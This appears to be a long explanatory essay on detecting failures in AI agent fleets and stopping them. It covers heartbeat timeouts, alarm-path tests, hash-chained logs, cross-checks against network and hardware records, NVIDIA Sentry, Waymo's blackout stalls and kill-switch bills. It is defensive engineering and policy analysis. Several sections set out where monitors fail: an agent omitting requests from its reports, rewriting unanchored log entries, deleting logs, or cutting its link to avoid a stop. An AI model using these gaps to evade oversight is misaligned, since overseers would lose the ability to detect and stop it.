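In 1996, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg worked out what a monitor can achieve even if it sometimes mistakes a working node for a crashed one. They studied failure detectors, programs that keep a list of nodes suspected of having crashed and can remove a node if the suspicion proves wrong. They judged a detector by its completeness, meaning whether it eventually suspects every crashed node, and its accuracy, meaning how well it avoids suspecting working ones.

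- Completeness: every node that crashes eventually goes on the list and stays there.
- Accuracy: nodes that are still running stay off the list.

A detector can be complete by suspecting every node, or accurate by suspecting none. Achieving both is harder, so Chandra and Toueg also defined a weaker form of accuracy, which allows mistakes as long as they eventually stop.

A detector can achieve this under partial synchrony, where delays have an unknown limit. Whenever a suspected node turns out to be running, the detector waits longer for that node in future. After enough mistakes, the wait exceeds the limit and the mistakes stop. But nobody can tell when that point has come, so an operator can't be certain that any particular suspicion is correct.

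A monitor's response to a suspected failure should therefore depend on how much disruption a mistake would cause. Asking a silent worker to reply over its other two routes disrupts almost nothing, so a monitor can do it after a few seconds. Fencing a healthy worker interrupts its agents, so the monitor should wait longer before doing that. Chandra and Toueg's definitions cover only crashes, so a detector that meets them won't catch a compromised worker that sends its heartbeats on time.

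### Choosing a timeout

Suppose each of the 1,000 workers sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, none get lost, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. The chance that a heartbeat takes longer than d seconds is e<sup>−d</sup>. The monitor tracks when each heartbeat is due and raises an alarm if one is more than a set number of seconds late.

| Time allowed after the heartbeat is due | Chance that a healthy worker's heartbeat is later | False alarms per day | Average time to notice a crash |
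|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.67% | 19,400 | 20 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.0045% | 131 | 25 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 0.00003% | 0.9 | 30 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0.0000002% | 0.006 | 35 seconds |

The workers send 2.88 million heartbeats a day, so even a tiny chance that one arrives late produces regular false alarms. A crash happens on average 15 seconds before the next heartbeat is due, which adds 15 seconds to each figure in the last column. Allowing 15 seconds looks best here, because it removes more than 99% of the false alarms and takes five seconds longer than allowing ten.

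Real networks also lose messages. If 1% of heartbeats disappear, the monitor raises about 29,000 false alarms a day, however long it waits for each heartbeat. Raising an alarm only after three missed heartbeats in a row reduces this to about three a day if the losses are independent, but increases the average time to notice a crash from 30 to 90 seconds.

A fixed timeout also becomes unsuitable when the network changes. Suppose congestion doubles the average delay to two seconds for an hour. Ignoring losses again, the 15-second timeout causes about 66 false alarms, compared with 0.04 in a normal hour.

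The phi accrual detector, which Naohiro Hayashibara and three colleagues published in 2004, adjusts to such changes. It estimates the distribution of arrival times from recent heartbeats and uses it to calculate a level of suspicion:

φ = −log<sub>10</sub>(the chance that a heartbeat from a healthy node would be at least this late)

A φ of 3 means that a healthy node's heartbeat would be this late once in 1,000 times. The original design assumed a normal distribution, but the formula works with others. With the exponential delays in the example, φ reaches 3 after 6.9 seconds and 6.5 after 15 seconds. Once the detector has updated its estimate during the congestion, φ takes 30 seconds to reach 6.5, so false alarms fall back to their normal rate but the monitor takes 15 seconds longer to detect a crash.

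Because φ rises gradually, an operator can set different responses at different values. At 3, the scheduler might stop giving the worker new tasks, and at 6.5 the monitor might alert an engineer. The wait also needs a fixed upper limit. Otherwise, the detector would keep extending it as the network slowly deteriorated, and a crash could go unnoticed for minutes.

### Alarms on missing data

Many monitoring rules compare a number with a limit, for example "alert if the gateways refuse more than 5% of requests". If no data arrives, the rule has nothing to compare, and in much monitoring software it then raises no alert.

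Missing data can also make an average misleading. Suppose the gateways refuse 1% of requests from the 700 workers in data centres A and B and 20% of requests from the 300 workers in C, and every worker makes the same number of requests. The overall rate is 6.7%, which is enough to raise the alert. If C's reports stop arriving, the monitor calculates the rate from A and B alone and shows 1%. The display should therefore include the number of workers each figure covers, here 700 out of 1,000.

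The monitor should take its list of expected workers from the inventory, not from the workers that have reported recently. Some software drops a machine from its list after a few minutes of silence, which is convenient when engineers retire old machines. In an oversight system, only someone authorised should remove a worker from the list.

If every silent worker triggered an alert, staff would get two or three alerts a day at the failure rate in the example. Nearly all would come from ordinary crashes, and staff might start dismissing them. When a single worker falls silent, an automatic response is more reliable. The model servers and the gateway can refuse the worker's requests until someone has inspected it, which does little harm if it really has crashed.

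The monitor could alert an engineer immediately if ten or more workers were silent at once. With an average of 2.3 workers down, independent crashes would put ten or more down only about 0.014% of the time, so a common cause is much more likely. If all 300 workers in data centre C fall silent, the monitor should send one alert naming the data centre instead of 300 separate alerts.

### Testing the alarm path

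When alerts can't reach anyone, operators see the same silence as when nothing is wrong. Engineers can check the delivery path with a test alert that fires all the time, and treat its absence as a warning. Prometheus, open-source monitoring software that many Kubernetes clusters run, is often set up with such an alert, called Watchdog.

1. The monitoring server evaluates a rule that is always true and sends the resulting alert every minute.
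2. The alert passes through the same software and network links as real alerts.
3. It reaches a separate service outside the deployment, which expects it.
4. If no test alert arrives for five minutes, the outside service calls the engineer on duty.

The operator then learns of a broken alarm path within about five minutes. Without the test, they might discover it only after a real alert failed to arrive.

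The outside service must have its own way to reach the engineer. If it used the deployment's login system or DNS, one fault could disable both the alarm path and the check on it. The test also covers only the steps the test alert passes through. If real alerts ring a phone but the test ends at a server, nobody will notice that the phone number is out of date. A weekly test call that the engineer has to acknowledge would cover that last step.

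A constantly firing alert doesn't show whether the monitoring rules recognise misbehaviour. To test that, the operator can have a test worker do something harmless but forbidden, such as requesting a blocked address set up for the test, and check that the right alert arrives. No software test can guarantee that people will then respond correctly. OpenAI's responders received the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the evaluation continue.

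### Keeping alerts ahead of bulk logs

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that long reasoning chains and large amounts of context make agent logs very big, often repetitive and hard to extract useful information from. If alerts share a queue with these logs, they can arrive too late.

Suppose each of the 1,000 workers produces one megabyte of logs a second, and the server that collects the logs can process two gigabytes a second. If the server goes down for ten minutes, the workers store 600 gigabytes of logs. When the server comes back, it takes five minutes to reach an alert at the end of the queue.

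Giving alerts their own queue and connection solves most of this. Reserving 1% of the server's capacity, or 20 megabytes a second, would be enough to process a 500-byte alert from every worker in 25 milliseconds. Alerts also need their own storage, because a disk full of debugging logs has no room for even an urgent alert.

The urgent queue also needs limits, because it becomes as slow as the queue it replaced if programmers mark every message as urgent. The collector can limit each worker to ten urgent messages a minute, count the excess, and raise an alert when a worker exceeds the limit. When storage runs out, the workers should delete routine entries first and record how many they deleted, so that the gap is visible. Monitoring also has to stay within a fixed share of the cluster's capacity, since a new monitoring service caused OpenAI's outage in December 2024.

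### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who takes over a worker may want to remove traces of the intrusion from its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to all the entries before it.

1. The worker writes entry number i, called e<sub>i</sub>.
2. It computes h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, e<sub>i</sub>), the hash of the previous hash together with the new entry.
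3. Every ten seconds, it signs the latest hash and the number of entries and sends them to three machines outside the deployment. This step is called anchoring.
4. Each outside machine records when the anchor arrived, never overwrites an old one, and raises an alarm if the next is overdue.
5. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the chain and compares the results with the anchors.

If someone changes entry 500, h<sub>500</sub> changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder who controls the worker can recompute all these hashes after making a change, so the chain alone isn't enough to detect tampering. The anchors expose the change because the intruder can't alter the copies on the outside machines.

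Suppose the anchor from 14:00:00 covers the first 8,000 entries, and an intruder takes over the worker at 14:00:07. Changing any of those 8,000 entries would produce a hash that doesn't match the anchor. The entries from the last seven seconds have no anchor yet, so the intruder could rewrite them undetected. With an anchor every ten seconds, a newly compromised node can rewrite at most its last ten seconds of entries, plus those from the short time an anchor takes to arrive. If takeovers happen at random moments, the average window is five seconds plus that delay.

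With 1,000 workers and three outside machines, anchoring requires 300 messages a second. At 150 bytes each, they total 45 kilobytes a second, a tiny fraction of the gigabyte of logs in the same example. Anchoring every second would shrink the window to one second and still use less than half a megabyte a second. But an anchor can only show that a log has changed and can't restore a deleted entry, so workers should also send the most important entries to another machine as soon as they write them.

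To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor who has only the latest hash must read that entry and every later one. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, makes this much quicker. With four entries, the worker hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting hashes together to get a single root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the worker supplies that entry, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchored root.

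Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind, called Certificate Transparency logs, to help expose certificates that an authority should not have issued.

A compromised worker could still send different roots to different outside machines, each matching a different version of the log. The outside machines can detect this by regularly comparing the roots they receive.

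### What an intact log can't show

A log that passes all these checks may still be false, because hashing preserves whatever the worker wrote. After an intruder takes over the worker, every new entry may be fabricated and still have a valid hash.

A log entry can also be accurate but misleading. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted identity, and this delays detection. A hash chain wouldn't help, since nobody altered the log.

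The operator also can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete. If entries are numbered, the operator can see that number 501 was removed, but an event that never received a number leaves no gap. The operator can reduce this problem by having the machine that carries out an action also record it. If the gateway logs every request before sending it on, the log includes every request that passes through it, whatever the worker reports. The guidance warns that some tools operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, and the gateway can't log actions that it doesn't carry out.

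In another scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Anchors would reveal the deletion, but only a copy stored elsewhere could show what the logs contained. The guidance recommends requiring human approval for any request to delete logs, which would probably have prevented the loss.

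### Watching from outside the node

Overseers can check routine reports against the same outside evidence that helps confirm a shutdown, such as network traffic and power use.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches and gateway | Traffic volumes; requests to outside services | Computation that sends nothing |
| Model servers | Requests to the model and its answers | Scripts; any model on the worker itself |
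| Identity service | Logins and the credentials it issues | Use of credentials from elsewhere |
| Hardware counters | Power use and chip activity | The purpose of the computation |

These sources are independent of the worker only if their data reaches the monitor without passing through software that the worker controls. Chip activity is hard to measure this way. NVIDIA has announced an optional service that monitors the use, configuration and errors of a customer's GPUs, but it includes a client program that the customer installs, so its readings are probably only as trustworthy as the machine the program runs on. A meter in the power outlet avoids this problem but gives much less detail.

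Monitoring can also run in the operating system's kernel, the part that controls everything else on the machine. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) includes probes that record programs' requests to the kernel as one layer of defence. The probes run outside the agent's own process, so they can record actions that the agent doesn't report. But they run on the same machine as the agent, so they become unreliable if an agent takes control of it.

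Suppose worker 417 reports that it made 40 requests to the model between 14:00 and 14:10 and has been idle since 14:04. The model servers recorded 95 requests under its identity, the last at 14:10. The gateway's count agrees with the worker's report, but the identity service issued the worker a new credential at 14:06, and the switch recorded steady traffic at its network ports throughout.

The worker may have left out 55 requests, another machine may be using its credentials, or the model servers may have miscounted. The traffic at the worker's own ports makes the last two explanations less likely. An operator can act before knowing which explanation is correct, because something is wrong in every case, and suspending worker 417's credentials limits the damage in the first two.

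Most disagreements will have innocent causes. Two machines whose clocks differ slightly, for example, may assign the same request to different ten-minute periods. Checking 1,000 workers every ten minutes takes 144,000 comparisons a day, so accidental mismatches in 0.1% of them would produce 144 false alerts. Comparing running totals instead avoids most of these. Requests near the boundary between two periods cause a small difference that soon disappears, while requests missing from the worker's reports make the difference grow.

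The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 likewise recommends that operators use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. It also recommends watching for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and having unusual patterns trigger an alert or a pause. It doesn't specify how long operators should tolerate missing data or how large a disagreement should prompt action.

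A gateway can watch for warning signs without relying on what the agent reports about itself. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests looking for sudden increases in request rate, unusually large data downloads, and repeated permission denials. An honest agent can cause any of these, for instance if its permissions are misconfigured, so they are reasons to investigate or pause the agent rather than proof of misbehaviour.

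### NVIDIA Sentry

Sentry puts the monitor on a separate processor inside the server. NVIDIA announced it on 28 September 2026 as part of a platform that also includes OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes and restricts what they can access.

According to a technical post of 21 October (NVIDIA, 2026), the agents run on the server's main processors, while Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a chip with its own processors that handles the server's network traffic. The DPU sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can inspect the agent's requests and the model's answers and enforce access rules without relying on the agent's reports. A component called Tower does this for network traffic.

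NVIDIA says another component, Argus, reads selected parts of the server's memory directly from the DPU, with no monitoring program on the server. According to NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, Argus takes information only from the kernel's records, which the company presents as a protection for users' privacy. These records could help check a worker's report of what it is running. If worker 417 lists two agent processes and the kernel's records contain three, the report is incomplete.

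According to *vera bluefield 4 stx*, an outside commentator's notes on NVIDIA's hardware, the tools for network and file traffic can block a request immediately, while Argus only reports to an external security platform. An operator who relies on Argus therefore needs a working alarm path and a test alert to check it.

Sentry's main advantage is that it should keep working after an agent or intruder has taken over the server's own software. That depends on the DPU's software being secure and on the only path to a model running through the DPU. In the example, each worker has three routes, so an engineer would have to confirm that agents can't reach a model by a route that bypasses the DPU.

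NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, much faster than the 35 seconds OpenAI claims for Control Room. But here too, the time needed to notice a problem may matter more. A forbidden address is easy to recognise immediately, while a series of permitted requests that together do harm may take much longer to detect.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test of OpenShell in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository over ten 30-minute and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

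The result supports having ordinary software check an AI reviewer's decisions, but it is weak evidence of how often the reviewer or the software would fail. If the decisions were independent, one error in 416 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 75. OpenShell's check had only one mistake to catch, and it caught it. NVIDIA also designed both the software and the test.

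Sentry is an optional part of the platform, and neither Biometric Update nor Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* reports an independent test of it. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, and notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. One flaw in NVIDIA's designs or software updates could therefore affect both, causing a common-cause failure. Records from another company's switches or power meters would give the operator a check that doesn't depend on NVIDIA.

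## Trade-offs between staying in service and staying stoppable

Engineers keep a service running through faults mainly in three ways. Replication runs several copies of it, failover moves work to a healthy machine when one fails, and local autonomy lets a site carry on after it loses contact with the others. All three can also keep the service running after operators order it to stop. A copy that misses the order keeps working, a scheduler replaces copies that have shut down, and an isolated data centre carries on as designed.

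Suppose a chatbot runs as several copies, any one of which can serve all the users. Each copy is down 1% of the time, each stop route fails 1% of the time, and all failures are independent.

| Design | Service unavailable | Stop misses at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one stop route | 1% | 1% |
| Three copies, one stop route each | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three copies, two stop routes each | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
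| Three copies that share one expiring permission | About 0.1% | Almost never |

Running three copies instead of one cuts downtime by a factor of 10,000 but triples the chance of an incomplete stop. Adding a second stop route to each copy removes most of that risk without making the service worse for users.

The last row uses a lease and assumes that machines outside the copies enforce the expiry and that the renewal service is down for longer than a lease 0.1% of the time. Any replacement has to run under the same permission as the copy it replaces, so failover works after a crash, when the permission is still valid, but not after a stop, when it isn't. The drawback is that the service can't be more reliable than whatever renews its permission.

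Neither remedy settles what a copy should do once every route has failed. If data centre C loses all contact, the copy there receives nothing whether or not the controllers outside order a stop, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a related result, the CAP theorem, in 2002. During a partition, a data store can't both answer every request and guarantee that its answers are up to date.

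Extra copies and faster machines don't help here, because the copy lacks information. A controller inside C can order a stop based on what she observes there, but she doesn't know what the others have decided. The operator can make such partitions rarer by adding routes, but still has to choose in advance what each worker will do when one happens.

### Safe states

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when someone stops it or it loses contact. For many programs the safe state is off, but for some, switching off is dangerous.

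| System | If it simply switches off | Safer condition | What has to keep working to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Users lose a half-written answer | Off, with a notice that points to other help | A web page |
| Agent paying an invoice | Money may leave the account with no record of it | No new payments; the current one completed or cancelled, and recorded | The payment gateway and its log |
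| Car in traffic | It blocks a lane or a junction | Parked out of the traffic | The sensors, brakes, steering and driving software |

Take an agent that is paying a supplier $12,000.

1. It records the intended payment in a log, with a unique reference number.
2. It sends the payment and the number to the bank.
3. The bank moves the money and confirms.
4. The agent marks the invoice as paid.

If the operator cuts the agent off before step 2, no money moves. If the operator cuts it off between steps 3 and 4, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and an employee or a replacement agent may pay it again. The reference number prevents this if the bank refuses a second payment with the same number, as many payment systems do.

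The operator could instead give the agent a minute to finish. That is reasonable during maintenance but unwise if the agent is the reason for the stop, because it could use the minute for something else. It is safer to stop the agent at once and have the gateway deal with the unfinished payment. The gateway reads the log, checks with the bank whether the payment went through, and completes the record or cancels the payment. It does this with ordinary code that engineers wrote beforehand, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

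A moving driverless car can't hand over its work like this. It has to keep driving until it finds somewhere to park, so a stop order must leave it enough autonomy to do that.

The vehicle industry calls a safe state a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, the SAE engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reports that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition, so that not every halt would qualify. Under the standard, a level 4 system has to reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, while it waits for remote help.

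### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service there. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation before going. Waymo introduced these checks early on, out of caution.

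A car that has sent a request waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that answers usually come promptly, and that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours after the lights began failing at about noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at their junctions. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

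Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and most crossings went well, but Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers.

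City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA's summary also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since there were 1,593 stops among 829 cars. The two accounts agree on retrievals, with the officials counting at least 63, or about 4% of the stops.

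The city also had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. The emergency department's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, Waymo also blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests from its cars, so the city's control channel to the fleet failed because of the same surge that made the city need it.

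A small shortfall in capacity can make a queue grow this badly. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it had per car, so this invented example assumes they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 38 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly, but if 44 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension, 220 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five and a half minutes.

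Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith considered whether the cars had lost their wireless links or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected poor management of the queue, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage did affect mobile phone networks, but Waymo's account and the large share of cars that eventually drove on unaided both point to the backlog.

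Waiting for confirmation is a sensible rule for one car at a dark traffic signal, where it delays a passenger by a minute or two, but a poor one for hundreds of cars at once. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. An operator who estimates the disruption from false stops by watching one machine and multiplying by the size of the fleet will greatly underestimate it.

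Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Both changes should shorten queues, but the second does so by giving the cars more autonomy in unusual conditions, when a human check is most likely to catch something. That trade-off seems fair, given how many signals the cars crossed without trouble.

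The officials who dealt with the consequences couldn't choose the cars' safe state. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood told the hearing the city cannot regulate Waymo because that power belongs to the state. The officials asked the company to follow the rules on keeping its cars away from emergency scenes and to work with them on plans for larger disasters.

### When to stop on lost contact

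An operator can compare the two possible mistakes with a simple rule. Let q be the chance that silence means danger, H the harm the system would then do by running unsupervised, and C the cost of a needless stop. Carrying on costs qH on average, because the harm follows only if there is danger. Stopping costs (1−q)C on average, because the stop is needless only if there is none. The system should stop on lost contact if

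qH > (1−q)C

With q at 0.001, the two sides are equal when H is 999 times C. If H is 10,000 times C, the expected loss is 10C from continuing and about 1C from stopping, so the system should stop. If H is 100 times C, the expected loss from continuing is only 0.1C, so it should continue. The first case may well apply to a laboratory testing a model that can break into other companies' networks, and the second almost certainly applies to a shop's customer-service chatbot.

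The rule simplifies by assuming that stopping prevents all the harm and that one enormous loss is no worse than many small ones with the same total. An operator that couldn't survive the enormous loss should stop sooner than the rule indicates.

Restricting a system can be better than stopping it or leaving it alone. Suppose a worker that loses contact can finish its current tasks but can't start new ones or make payments. If this restriction costs a tenth as much as a full stop and prevents 80% of the harm, the average costs, again with q = 0.001, are as follows.

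| Harm if the silence means danger | Carry on | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100C | 0.10C | 0.12C | 1.0C |
| 500C | 0.50C | 0.20C | 1.0C |
| 10,000C | 10C | 2.1C | 1.0C |

Restricting the agent is better than either of the other two options when H is between about 125 and 4,500 times C. The restriction needs an enforcer that the agent doesn't control and that is on the agent's side of the break, such as a gateway in the same data centre.

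The right response also changes as a silence continues, because most harmless breaks are short. If nine in ten harmless breaks end within ten minutes and dangerous silences don't end by themselves, q rises from 0.001 to about 0.01 after ten minutes of silence. A full stop is then better than carrying on if H is more than about 100 times C, compared with 999 times at the start. An operator could therefore have a silent worker try its other routes for the first minute, operate under the restrictions for the next nine, and then stop.

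All of this depends on q, which nobody can measure well because the dangerous cases are rare. In the example with 1,000 workers, about 2.3 fail each day, or 840 a year. If one silence a year comes from an agent that has escaped control, q is about 0.0012 and the break-even harm is about 840 times C. If there is one such case in ten years, the break-even harm is about 8,400 times C. An operator needs a better estimate of q only if its H lies between those two figures.

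Circumstances can change q far more than better statistics would. Silence after a stop order is much more suspicious than silence during normal operation. In the earlier example, each worker that failed to acknowledge a stop had about a 4% chance of still running, so the operator should cut a worker off if the harm is more than 24 times the cost.

The value of q also depends on the rule the operator adopts. If workers carry on when they lose contact, an agent or intruder that wants to avoid a stop has a reason to cut the link, and silence becomes more dangerous than past records suggest. Having workers stop when they lose contact gives anyone who wants to take the service down a reason to cut the link, and false stops become more common. An operator who expects deliberate interference therefore shouldn't estimate either number from records of accidental outages.

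### The hazards of a central stop

Some people oppose a dependable central stop on the grounds that it would be dangerous in itself. Their argument has five steps.

1. A dependable stop allows whoever controls it to halt everything in its scope quickly, even if others object.
2. Over enough years, someone will probably capture that power or misuse it.
3. Hospitals, payment systems and other critical services will come to depend on the AI systems in its scope.
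4. A wrongful stop will therefore do serious harm sooner or later, and a more dependable stop will do more, because nobody can get around it.
5. This harm could exceed the harm that the stop prevents.

The first step is true by definition. The second is plausible even at low yearly odds, since a 1% chance of capture or misuse each year would add up to an 18% chance over 20 years. In 2022, an intruder gained this kind of control over Viasat's modems.

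Evidence for the third step comes partly from companies that sell security products. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that workflows built around a model could break overnight if it became unavailable, and that triggering a kill switch too aggressively could do economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. If he is right, shutting down one model could disrupt many of them at once.

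Requiring several controllers to approve an order makes capture less likely. This works less well against a government or an employer that can pressure all the controllers at once, so some of them should answer to different organisations.

If each shutdown key can stop only one data centre or one kind of agent, a thief who steals a key can halt less of the system. But the operator then needs several orders to respond to a fault that is present everywhere, which takes longer, unless the operator also keeps a broad order that requires more approvals.

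Backup systems reduce dependence on the AI system. A hospital that can return to an older program or to paper loses little more than some efficiency during a shutdown. However, the backup must not share the fault that caused the shutdown. If the primary system is a compromised agent and the backup is a copy of the same model with the same credentials, switching to the backup undoes the shutdown.

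These replies weaken steps 2 to 4 without refuting them, and step 5 depends on how large the two harms are, which nobody knows. The argument also compares a central stop with no stop at all, but companies and cloud providers can already turn their systems off, and governments can find ways to make them. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the US Department of Commerce had to use an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down two of Anthropic's models. Since this power already exists, rules for notice, appeal and review would probably make it less dangerous. The argument is strongest against a single switch that covers every provider, because no backup would be out of that switch's reach.

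### What laws and bills require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, is the most detailed proposal. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the operating company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Homeland Security secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

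The secretary would also have to consider asking for graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would weigh the risk of these measures disrupting critical infrastructure.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the bill, these incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of a goal nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get neither direct access to the company's servers nor a universal switch.

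The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other means, which fits the principle that an acknowledgement needs separate evidence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but the request wouldn't suspend the order.

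Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system, but for one that earned $50 billion a year from it, it would be less than four hours' revenue. Under the bill, a company would also avoid a penalty for a technical defect it corrected within 30 days of discovering it, so one whose stop system failed the first time it was needed might pay nothing.

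The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, while the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that agents on the open internet are no longer in structured testing, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment. The model's unreleased status is harder to argue around, because the bill also requires that the company offer the system to others.

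The AI Emergency Button Act gives the government less power. Its Senate sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, says it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

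Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff and those that help run critical infrastructure. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, a separate rule generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

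These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He may have a better chance then. He will join the House leadership in January, and Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

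Neither the Kill Switch Act nor Article 14 specifies much of what makes a stop dependable.

| Property | Kill Switch Act | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery when routes fail | No requirement | No requirement |
| Proof that an order is genuine | No requirement | No requirement |
| Time allowed | "As soon as practicable" after an emergency order | No limit |
| Coverage of sub-agents, queued jobs and other copies | Not specified | Not specified |
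| Confirmation | Company confirms, government verifies | No requirement |
| Safe state | Backup or earlier version, as an option | Required but not defined |
| Behaviour on lost contact | No requirement | No requirement |

The AI Act's next article requires robustness and cybersecurity in more general terms and mentions backup plans, which partly fills the first two gaps. But the company in the example could probably satisfy the American bill with one controller, one route and unsigned orders, as long as they worked during the inspection.

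Legislators have good reasons to leave such details out, since a stop time that suits a chatbot doesn't suit a car and any figure would soon be out of date. But the details have to appear somewhere. The Kill Switch Act would have the department publish voluntary standards within 180 days, a deadline three months after the one for the binding rules. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents.

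Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that companies should be required to have a way to shut down their AI systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares this capability to the brakes that let cars go fast, because developers who can stop their agents will be able to use them for more important work. Guccione thinks a kill switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of a vendor's promises. Some evidence suggests that companies won't adopt such controls unprompted. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

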